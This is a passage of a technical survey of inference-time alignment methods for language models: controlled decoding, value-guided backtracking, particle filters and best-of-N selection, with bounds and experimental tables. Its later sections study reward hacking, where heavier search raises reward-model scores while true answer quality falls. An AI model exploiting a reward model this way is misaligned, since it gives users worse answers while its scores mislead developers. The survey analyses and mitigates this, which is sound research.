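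|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bad ending | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| A, good ending | 0.25 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.39 |

The tilted policy therefore begins with A about 61 per cent of the time. A is the better start because the decoder can steer again afterwards. After A, both methods choose the good ending with a probability of 0.88, since nothing is left to forecast. The expected reward is then 1.76, and subtracting the 0.33 nats of KL divergence from steering toward the good ending leaves a net value of 1.43. Controlled Decoding assigns A a value of only 1, its average reward without steering.

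At λ = 1 the mistake lowers the score only slightly. Controlled Decoding scores 1.217 on the whole-response objective, against a best possible 1.240. The gap depends on the steering strength. The tilted policy begins with A 50.1 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 98.7 per cent at λ = 5, while Controlled Decoding does so 50 per cent of the time at both. The two optima are nearly the same when steering is weak or when the candidates' possible rewards vary by similar amounts.

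### The exact next-token rule

As noted earlier, the tilted policy's next-token probabilities depend on the average of exp(λr) over the base model's completions. Call this average W:

W(x, y_≤t) = E_{z∼π_ref( · | x, y_≤t)} [ exp(λ r(x, y_≤t z)) ]

For the prompt alone, W(x) is the normalizing constant Z(x). The tilted policy's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all responses that begin with that prefix:

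π_λ(y_≤t | x) = Σ_z π_ref(y_≤t z | x) exp(λ r(x, y_≤t z)) / Z(x) = π_ref(y_≤t | x) W(x, y_≤t) / Z(x)

Dividing this expression for the prefix with v appended by the same expression for the prefix alone gives the next-token probability:

π_λ(v | prefix) = π_ref(v | prefix) W(prefix, v) / W(prefix)

In the example, W is (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19 for A and e = 2.72 for B, which gives A its 61 per cent. Controlled Decoding uses exp(λV) in place of W, so it averages the rewards before taking the exponential. When rewards vary little, log W is approximately λV plus λ²/2 times the variance of the reward, and Controlled Decoding omits the variance term.

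The gap disappears for yes-or-no attributes. If acceptable responses get a weight of 1 and all others get 0, W is the probability that the finished text is acceptable, which FUDGE's classifier estimates.

*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for rewards that are sums of token rewards. Its reward compares the model's probabilities under two added texts, one describing the reasoning as excellent and the other as wrong. Although every token has its own reward, the exact rule also includes a factor for the rewards of later tokens, which can be correctly left out only at the last token. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning leave out the same kind of factor.

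Tan and colleagues reduce the error by scoring blocks of K tokens. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a response of T tokens, they bound the total error by λ r_max T(T − K)/(2K), where r_max is the largest possible token reward. For 100 tokens in blocks of ten, the bound is 450 λ r_max. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this bound is informative only if λ r_max is below 1/450. Their algorithm also keeps the highest-scoring candidates instead of sampling, so the bound does not guarantee that its output is a sample from the target distribution.

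The exact rule replaces V with W, which is harder to learn because it can depend on very rare completions. Suppose one completion in a thousand earns a reward of 2 and the rest earn 0. At λ = 5, the rare completion contributes most of W, which is about 23. A sample of 100 completions misses it about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate of W is then 1. The estimate of V from the same sample is 0, which is off by only 0.002.

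### Rejecting tokens instead of whole responses

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of sampling the tilted policy and examines how errors in W affect them. The simplest exact method, rejection sampling, needs no value function. It draws complete responses from the base model, accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(λr), until one is accepted. The number of attempts grows with the largest ratio of a response's tilted probability to its base probability, which the paper calls the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

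In the main example, the base model chooses each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable only if it contains no c. Rejection sampling needs an average of (3/2)^H attempts to produce an acceptable response of H tokens, which is about 3,300 attempts for 20 tokens and 10^70 for 400.

Action-level rejection sampling accepts or rejects each action, which can be a token or a block. For tokens, it proposes a token v from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to W(prefix, v). In the example, it rejects every c immediately and needs an average of 1.5 proposals per token, or 600 for a 400-token response. If there are few enough candidates, the decoder can compute all their probabilities instead of proposing and rejecting. It then works like Controlled Decoding with W in place of exp(λV).

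Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that methods that can only sample complete responses and evaluate their rewards cannot match this saving in general. In the worst case, they need a number of evaluations proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. This is a strong reason to train a value function, as long as its errors do not cancel the benefit.

### How small errors accumulate

To show that they can, Rohatgi and colleagues use an estimate of W in the three-letter example that is too high by a small fraction whenever the latest token is a, and correct otherwise. With a 10 per cent error, action-level sampling chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5.

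The bias barely affects any single token, but it is always in the same direction. The total variation distance from the target grows with the square root of the length until it nears its maximum. At 400 tokens, the distance is about 0.37. For instance, a correct sampler produces at least 205 a's about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the flawed one. At 10,000 tokens, the distance is about 0.98, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

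An error of this size would be hard to avoid in practice. If W is computed as exp(λV) with λ = 5, an error of only 0.019 in V is enough to overestimate W by 10 per cent. Every response is still free of c, and the average share of a's rises only from 50 to 52.4 per cent. The failure matters when the user needs the output to represent the whole range of acceptable responses in the right proportions.

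Another of their examples shows a loss of reward. Each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and λ equals the number of tokens. The tilted policy chooses 1 with a probability of 0.73. Suppose the value function always gives each prefix the correct W of the prefix one token shorter. Every estimate is then within a factor of two of the truth. But because the estimate does not depend on the latest token, all candidates get the same estimate, and the decoder follows the base model, with an average reward of 0.50 instead of 0.73.

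### When the estimates are consistent

Errors do not build up in this way if the value function is consistent, meaning that its estimate for each prefix equals the base model's average of the estimates one token later:

Ŵ(prefix) = Σ_v π_ref(v | prefix) Ŵ(prefix, v)

Here Ŵ is the approximate version of W. A consistent Ŵ is the exact value function for some other reward, so the decoder samples exactly from that reward's tilted policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, the total variation distance is at most √(2 log κ). For κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.44 at any length. Without consistency, their bound is H times as large.

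One way to guarantee consistency is to define Ŵ through a second language model π̃, multiplying the previous estimate by π̃(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix) at each token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why value functions defined implicitly by language models have seemed better at guiding individual tokens. The practical benefit is limited because steering π_ref with such a function at full strength is the same as sampling from π̃. Proxy tuning applies the ratio between two small models to a different, larger base model, which generally breaks consistency.

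Consistency also does not make per-token errors harmless. If π̃ favours a over b by 10 per cent at every token, the errors in Ŵ multiply along the response, and κ grows with its length. The bound is useful only if the estimates for long prefixes are also accurate.

### Sampling with backtracking

Inconsistent estimates can still be useful. In the example with the late value function, the estimate for a prefix contains no information about its latest token, but the next estimates show whether that token was a good choice. By then, a decoder that never deletes tokens can't remove a bad one.

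Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the decoder delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 to sample solutions of combinatorial problems using approximate counts. It works as follows:

1. The walk starts from the empty response.
2. At each prefix, appending token v has the weight π_ref(v | prefix) Ŵ(prefix, v), as in action-level sampling. Deleting the latest token has the weight Ŵ(prefix).
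3. With a probability of one half, the walk stays where it is, which prevents it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. Otherwise, it picks a move at random in proportion to the weights.
4. A finished response gets its true weight, exp(λr), instead of an estimate. From there, the walk can only stay or delete the last token.
5. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the current text if it is a finished response, and starts again if not.

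With the late value function, the walk is more likely to delete bad tokens. When it moves, it deletes the last token of the prefix with probability 0.65 if that token is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1.

The proof that errors in Ŵ do not change the target rests on a symmetry. The link between a prefix and the same prefix with v appended has the weight π_ref(prefix, v | x) Ŵ(prefix, v), and the walk uses this same weight from either end. It chooses each move in proportion to the link weights, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of that text's links. A finished response has only one link, with weight π_ref(y | x) exp(λr), so the walk visits finished responses in the proportions of the tilted policy. Errors in Ŵ change only how much time the walk spends on unfinished text and how quickly it converges.

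Suppose every estimate for an unfinished response is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of finished responses is within a total variation distance of δ from the tilted policy after roughly

H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the number of steps rises sixteenfold, but the walk still converges to the correct distribution. Action-level sampling would never reach it, no matter how long it ran.

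The factor H² makes the walk slow. With perfect estimates, extending and deleting have equal weight, so the length of the text goes up and down at random, and covering a distance of H takes about H² moves. A 400-token response therefore takes on the order of 160,000 moves instead of 400. The walk may also end on an unfinished prefix, and repeating it until it ends on a finished response raises the bound to about H³. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses brings the bound back to H².

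### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem requires the exact final reward and a limit on the error at every prefix. "Exact" means only that the walk can evaluate its assigned reward. If a reward model overrates a bad response, the walk will sample that response too often even when both requirements are met.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for value functions that are accurate only on average, and it also does not need the exact final reward. It requires that the value estimates not be too high or too low by a large factor, on average over prefixes drawn from the tilted policy. The walk then gives most of the target's typical responses at least a minimum share of their correct probability. For 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows a typical response to be up to about 58,000 times less likely than it should be. This shortfall grows linearly with length,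 not exponentially, but the result guarantees little about the quality of a single sample. The number of steps grows with H⁵.

Standard training does not ensure even this average accuracy. Methods such as CD-FUDGE minimize squared error on text from the base model, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that several natural guarantees of that kind are not enough. Suppose only one sequence of 40 binary tokens is acceptable. The correct W for any prefix of up to 20 tokens is at most one in a million, so estimating it as zero adds almost no squared error. But the decoder then has to get the first 21 tokens right by chance before it reaches a non-zero estimate, which takes about a million attempts on average.

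Low average error on the base model's text can also hide large errors on the rare prefixes that the tilted policy favours. This mismatch led Liu and colleagues to refit their value function on steered text. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces a value function good enough for their theorems.

### How VGB performed

The experiments used yes-or-no rewards and, in most cases, trained value functions. To save time, the tested version of VGB stopped at the first finished response instead of running for a fixed number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output, so the theorem does not directly cover the version they tested.

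In the three-letter example with a trained value function, VGB came closer to the target than action-level sampling, and its advantage grew as the length increased from five to ten tokens. Another task resembled the late value function, in that the quality of some choices was hard to learn until the next token revealed it. With partly trained value functions, VGB found acceptable responses faster than action-level sampling, even counting its extra steps.

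Rohatgi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a small language model trained on balanced strings of brackets. They chose an unusual opening that the model rarely completed correctly and sampled 3,000 completions with each method, without using the true reward.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Action-level sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
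| Blockwise, best of 8 single tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise, best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Blockwise decoding with eight single-token candidates was the most accurate, but it produced only 18 distinct correct strings. VGB was nearly as accurate and produced 137. The momentum version of VGB tends to keep moving in the same direction, which avoids much of the back-and-forth. It needed a fifth as many steps as the original and was slightly more accurate.

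Rohatgi and colleagues then measured how well the methods reproduced the target's distribution of opening brackets, this time giving them the true final reward. VGB had a lower error than action-level sampling for all twelve openings tested. The momentum version was no better than action-level sampling overall, so it seems to gain speed by reproducing this distribution less accurately. Plain rejection sampling, which is exact, needed 276 to 981 steps per correct string, compared with 315 to 508 for VGB, and it needed fewer steps than VGB for two of the twelve openings. The methods had only 17 tokens to generate, too few for much of VGB's exponential advantage over rejection sampling to appear.

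One test needed no trained value function. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it did unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method, locally constrained decoding, blocks any token that contains the letter. One of its outputs was about a party with "two hamburgars". The decoder had apparently written most of the word before the ban ruled out the normal spelling, and it could not go back and replace the word.

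VGB used the estimate α^(H−h) for any text of h tokens without an "e", and zero for any text with one. The constant α is a rough guess at the chance that the next token will avoid the letter. At α = 0.5, VGB deletes the latest token in 36 per cent of its moves if the base model has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding "e" next, and in 83 per cent if that chance is 10 per cent. For α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

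The same small Qwen model also wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's outputs matched the target's range of lengths better than those of action-level sampling, but the two methods differed little in the types of data or the variety of test cases. VGB also produced valid test cases more often. This advantage disappeared when the value function used the model's internal state at only the latest token instead of an average over all tokens, so backtracking evidently depends on what the value function can detect. None of the experiments used a learned reward for helpfulness or harmlessness or generated more than about 50 tokens, so they do not show how VGB would perform on ordinary chat responses.

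### Particle filters

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, corrects errors without deleting tokens. It develops many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. The base model adds a token to each of N particles.
2. Each particle gets the weight Ŵ(new prefix) / Ŵ(old prefix).
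3. The algorithm draws N particles at random in proportion to these weights. It may copy a promising particle several times and drop a poor one.
4. The cycle repeats until the responses are finished.

The weights along any one response multiply to Ŵ(finished response) / Ŵ(prompt), because every intermediate estimate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. If Ŵ is 10 per cent too high for one prefix, the particle's weight is too high at that step and too low by the same factor at the next. As *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains, the choice of prefix score therefore changes the variance of the weights but not the target. The expected final score, which here is W, minimizes that variance.

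With a limited number of particles, all copies of a good prefix that Ŵ underrates may disappear before the next step can cancel the error. More particles reduce this risk.

Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether particle filters could match VGB's guarantees. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves strong guarantees for them under the same assumptions about the value function. It also shows that a slightly modified VGB is, in a sense, equivalent to a particle filter that samples each particle's continuations independently. The prefixes VGB's walk visits between returns to the empty response match those the filter generates. This is useful in practice because particles can run in parallel, whereas the steps of the walk must run one after another.

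### Faster walks and other kinds of model

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* places VGB within a broader class of random processes that can return to earlier states. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) proves that VGB's quadratic number of queries is essentially optimal when the algorithm has no information about the target beyond the approximate values. Fewer queries are enough if the target belongs to a known and sufficiently small set of distributions. A faster general method would therefore need more information about the target, not just a better backtracking rule.

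To correct an early mistake, VGB also has to delete everything after it. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, avoid this by using models that start with every position masked and can fill them in any order. Their walk can erase a token at any position and leave the rest in place. Applying VGB's rule unchanged to these models would make convergence exponentially slow, because the numbers of ways to fill and to erase positions change as the text fills up. Jeon and colleagues add a factor that balances the two and prove that the number of steps is again quadratic in the length. When repairing faulty bracket strings, their method reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than the left-to-right version.

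Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend the approach to images and robot plans, where the model removes noise in stages and backtracks by adding some noise again. As with text, errors in the intermediate scores do not change the target if the final reward is exact. But the steps that add noise must correctly reverse the steps that remove it, and a mismatch can bias the result however long the process runs.

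## Whether more search improves answers or exploits the reward model

A sampler that reproduces the tilted policy exactly also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. Comparing more candidates can therefore improve the responses or raise their scores without improving them, which is called reward hacking. Most of the theory concerns best-of-N, because a single number, N, controls the amount of search.

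### Why the highest score misleads

A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Sampling more candidates increases the chance of a large error, so the highest score tends to overstate the response's quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually exceeds the item's true value.

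Search can improve answers even when the reward model overestimates their quality. Suppose quality and the reward model's error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 2 points above the mean is then 1 point better than the mean on average, and one that scores 3 points above is 1.5 points better. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than those scoring just below them.

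For example, suppose 89 per cent of the base model's responses are ordinary, 10 per cent are good and 1 per cent are bad responses that the reward model overrates. Their true qualities are 0.5, 1 and 0, and their reward-model scores are 0.5, 1 and 1.2. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever it draws one, and an ordinary response only if it draws nothing else. The expected quality is therefore 0.99^N − 0.5 × 0.89^N.

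| N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 1.18 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at about N = 16 samples. After that, extra samples mainly increase the chance that at least one is bad, from 15 per cent at N = 16 to 47 per cent at N = 64. The average reward-model score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality.

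### The limit set by coverage

How much of this loss could a better algorithm avoid? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study algorithms that can draw complete responses from the base model and look up each one's probability and score. Write r\* for the true reward, which the algorithm never sees. The reward model's squared error is an average over the base model's own responses:

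ε² = E_{y∼π_ref} [ ( r(x, y) − r\*(x, y) )² ]

The algorithm competes with some better policy π\*. Coverage measures how much π\* raises the probabilities of its own responses:

C = E_{y∼π\*} [ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

In the example, the policy that returns only good responses makes each of them ten times as likely as the base model does, so C = 10. A lower C means the base model covers the desired responses better.

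Coverage matters because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the reward model's average absolute error on responses from π\* to at most √(C ε²). If those responses make up one in 25 of the base model's outputs and all the error falls on them, the typical error on them is five times ε.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can escape this problem entirely. For any algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε and a policy π\* with coverage of at most C for which the algorithm's average true reward falls short of that of π\* by at least

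¼ √(C ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the shortfall is at least 0.125 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. With C = 100, it is at least 0.25. Drawing more samples does not help, because the bound holds for any N. A more accurate reward model would lower the bound, as would a base model that writes good responses more often. But the bound describes the worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may occur where they do little damage.

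### Why best-of-N falls short of the limit

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound best-of-N's shortfall, leaving out constants and logarithms, by

C/N + √(N ε²)

The C/N term reflects the risk that none of the N sampled responses is as good as those of π\*. This risk shrinks as N grows. The other term, √(N ε²), reflects reward hacking. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does, so its coverage coefficient is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives √(N ε²). In some constructed problems, the loss does grow at this rate.

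The best compromise is an N proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If developers reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.001, the lower bound on any algorithm's shortfall would fall a hundredfold, but the upper bound guaranteed for best-of-N would fall only about 22-fold. The best N also varies by prompt, and nobody knows it in advance.

The difficulty is that N has two jobs. It determines how many responses the algorithm sees and also how far the output can move from the base model. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates them. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

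E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) (C_π − 1)/2

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π itself. The penalty is the χ² divergence from the base model, and it takes the place of the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. The solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) max{ 0, λ( r(x, y) − τ ) }

with the cut-off τ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm samples from it approximately by rejection:

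1. The base model writes N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm finds the τ for which the average of max{ 0, λ(r − τ) } over these responses is 1.
3. It goes through a set of base-model responses in order and accepts each with probability (r − τ)/(r_max − τ), where r_max is the highest possible score. It never accepts a response that scores below τ.
4. It returns the first response it accepts.

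In the example, τ is 0.56 when λ = 20. The algorithm rejects every ordinary response but accepts 69 per cent of the good ones and all the bad ones. Because good responses are ten times as common as bad ones, it returns a good one 87 per cent of the time, after about 13 draws on average. Average quality is therefore 0.87, and increasing N does not lower it.

The ordinary tilted policy does worse here. Its quality does not exceed 0.69 at any λ, because an exponential weighting strong enough to suppress ordinary responses gives too much weight to the bad ones. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the tilted policy can miss the optimal guarantee whatever the value of λ. Sampling it by rejection can also require very many draws. At λ = 10, a response with a reward of 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of a response with a reward of 0, whereas the χ² method never makes a response more than 11 times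 as likely as before.

With the best λ, InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower bound up to a constant. For any fixed λ, its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. The best λ depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so a developer still has to tune λ.

### What happened on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, counting a response as good if its final answer was correct. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew samples of N = 8,192 from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for the smallest reward model tested, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM.

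| Base model | OASST: best-of-N | OASST: Pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N | ArmoRM: Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, searching through 8,192 responses gave worse answers than taking the first one, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented the loss. With the strong one, InferenceTimePessimism's caution did not help, and best-of-N matched or beat it in every comparison, by a wide margin for Mistral. In one problem examined closely, ArmoRM's highest-scoring wrong answer scored below its highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-N would always choose a correct answer once N was large enough.

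The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses its best λ but fixes N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues expected this for right-or-wrong tasks, where the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. They prove that a tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. Their theory predicts a larger advantage for InferenceTimePessimism on tasks with graded rewards, but a small test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show which method was better.

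Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that InferenceTimePessimism penalizes all unusual responses alike, including better ones. Their method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error measures how unfamiliar a new response is, and best-of-N subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. With Llama 3.2 3B and OASST on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 per cent accuracy and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512, where the penalized version reached 81.1 per cent.

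The penalty accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model gave 80.3 per cent. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty alone scored highest at N = 512, with 22.1 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the penalty and reward model together and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone.

### Measuring success by win rate

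Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average reward and squared error are the right measures. Block also co-wrote the earlier analysis. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N picks. People also usually compare responses rather than assign them numerical rewards, so a true numerical reward may not exist.

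They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, roughly how often it ranks two base-model responses in the wrong order. In the example with ordinary, good and bad responses, ε_pw is about 2 per cent.

Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the reward model's estimate of best-of-N's win rate is off by at most N ε_pw, where ε_pw is the fraction of response pairs the reward model misorders. If it misorders one pair in a thousand, the estimate for best-of-50 is off by at most 5 percentage points.

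The remaining question is how much of π\* best-of-N can imitate. Let E_M be the average of max{ 0, π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − M } over base-model responses. This is the part of π\* that lies above M times the base model's probabilities. Leaving out constants, Sriraman and Block show that for any M, best-of-N's win rate falls short of that of π\* by at most

(M + N) ε_pw + E_M + exp(−N/M)

They also show that in the worst case, any algorithm of this kind has a shortfall of about M ε_pw + E_M at the best choice of M. When N is M log(1/ε_pw), the expression for best-of-N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal. For example, if π\* makes no response more than ten times as likely as the base model does and ε_pw is 0.001, the expression for best-of-69 is about 0.08 and the worst-case limit is about 0.01.

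This is consistent with the earlier result because the two papers measure different losses. The hard cases for average reward involve rare responses that the reward model badly misjudges. These can change the average greatly but decide only a few comparisons. Suppose a method returns an answer 0.1 points better than usual 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. Its win rate is 95 per cent whether the dangerous answer is 1 point worse than usual or 100 points worse, but the average change in reward is +0.045 in the first case and −4.9 in the second. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward.

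For right-or-wrong tasks, win rate and average reward are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Both also find that too large an N leads to reward hacking. Win rate suits comparisons of everyday chat responses, but average reward is better when rare failures have serious consequences.

To stop reward hacking, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top-scoring N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the method picks from the top 100. As N grows, its output distribution approaches the base model's distribution restricted to its top-scoring tenth, where no response is more than ten times as likely as under the base model. The bound on the method's shortfall is M ε_pw + E_M + 1/N, so extra samples no longer weaken the guarantee. In the running example, a tenth of the picks are bad and the rest are good,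 so the average quality is 0.90.

Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, this rule needs no cut-off calculation or rejection step. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the χ² method does arbitrarily worse by win rate. But M still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers can set N well. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments.

### Predicting the peak and tuning for it

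If quality rises and then falls, a developer needs to find the peak. Khalaf and colleagues rank responses by score and let u be the fraction of base-model draws that a response outscores, as in the earlier calculation of best-of-N's KL divergence. Writing q(u) for the true quality at each rank, the average quality of best-of-N is

∫₀¹ q(u) N u^(N−1) du

They conclude that as N grows, this average must follow one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls to a single low point and then rises. They call the third pattern reward hacking and describe it as inevitable, but it is inevitable only under certain conditions, chiefly that quality increases with score at the bottom of the ranking and decreases at the top. If quality never decreases with score, the average never falls as N grows.

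The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.90 and 0.95 and between 0.999 and 0.9995, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality is then 0.27 at N = 13, 0.07 at N = 150 and 0.25 at N = 1,386, so it peaks twice as N grows. The proof uses a result about functions that stay fixed as N changes, but applies it to a function that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if quality rises to a single peak along the ranking and then falls.

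Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the N at which average quality stops changing:

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N log u is positive for ranks above exp(−1/N) and negative below. At N = 16, quality in the top 6 per cent of responses therefore counts positively in the equation, and quality in the rest counts negatively. A standard root-finding procedure gives a solution of about 16.5 in the running example. If there are two peaks, the procedure could stop at the low point between them.

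HedgeTune requires a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and true quality ratings. The ratings might come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every request. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(λr) instead of always taking the top one, and Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random N. If scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same average score.

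In a realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs, and treated the larger model's scores as the truth. Where reward hacking occurred, tuning N or λ recovered the peak in the larger model's score. Some small models' scores matched the larger model's so poorly that the best setting was to ignore them. These results show that tuning works when the ratings used for it match the final test, but not that the larger model's scores reflect human judgment.

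Softer selection has also helped in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that replacing the top choice among 75 candidates with a soft choice modestly raised safe task completion, from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent.

### Which rewards can be learned at all

All of this analysis takes the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when data alone are enough to learn a good selection rule. In their setting, each response is either acceptable or not, and the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. The training data consist of prompts, each with k responses from the base model labeled as acceptable or not. The learner must pick an acceptable response from k new candidates.

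If the base model writes an acceptable response at least 10 per cent of the time, 47 candidates contain one with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Whether the learner can recognize it depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. For a class of rules, this is the size of the largest set of response pairs for which the rules allow every possible pattern of winners. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the winner is acceptable while the other is not. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of rules is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

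Suppose each rule in the class accepts responses up to some unknown length. A longer response can never be acceptable when a shorter one is not, so the dimension is zero and the learner can pick the shortest candidate. If the class also contains rules that require a minimum length, the dimension is one, because the learner can tell from a single pair with only one acceptable response whether shorter or longer is better. If the class contains every possible rule, the dimension is infinite, and the learner can't use labels on some pairs to judge the others.

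For a learnable class, the learner trains a model to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates. The amount of training data required may depend on k, the number of candidates, so the theorem does not guarantee that a rule trained on a fixed dataset will stay reliable as k grows. It also does not cover graded rewards or true rules outside the assumed class.

### From complete responses to tokens and blocks

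The guarantees for best-of-N require that the reward model scores complete responses from the base model and that no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. Token-level and blockwise methods change both conditions. They score unfinished text that earlier choices have already moved away from what the base model usually writes.

When a method chooses a response in steps, the changes in probability at each step multiply together. In the earlier example of blockwise decoding with 24 blocks, the four choices together can make a response up to 1,296 times as likely. If ε_pw is 0.001, the bound N ε_pw is 2.4 per cent for best-of-24. Replacing N with 1,296 gives 130 per cent, which is too high to guarantee anything. A token-level method that raises the probability of each chosen token by only 10 per cent makes a 100-token response almost 14,000 times as likely.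 The number of candidates that blockwise decoding scores is therefore a poor measure of the risk, although these figures are upper limits and do not prove that it exploits the reward model more.

Sriraman and Block's remedy would compound in the same way. Picking at random from the top third of blocks at each of four steps would allow a factor of up to about 3⁴ = 81, so a developer would need to set the limit for the whole response and divide it among the steps. None of the papers discussed here tests this.

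Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied stepwise search directly. Their decoder keeps k partial solutions, extends each in k ways and keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² results. They assume one correct candidate among n, with a true quality Δ higher than the others, and normally distributed scoring noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates rises by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), so they estimate that the largest useful pool is

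n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

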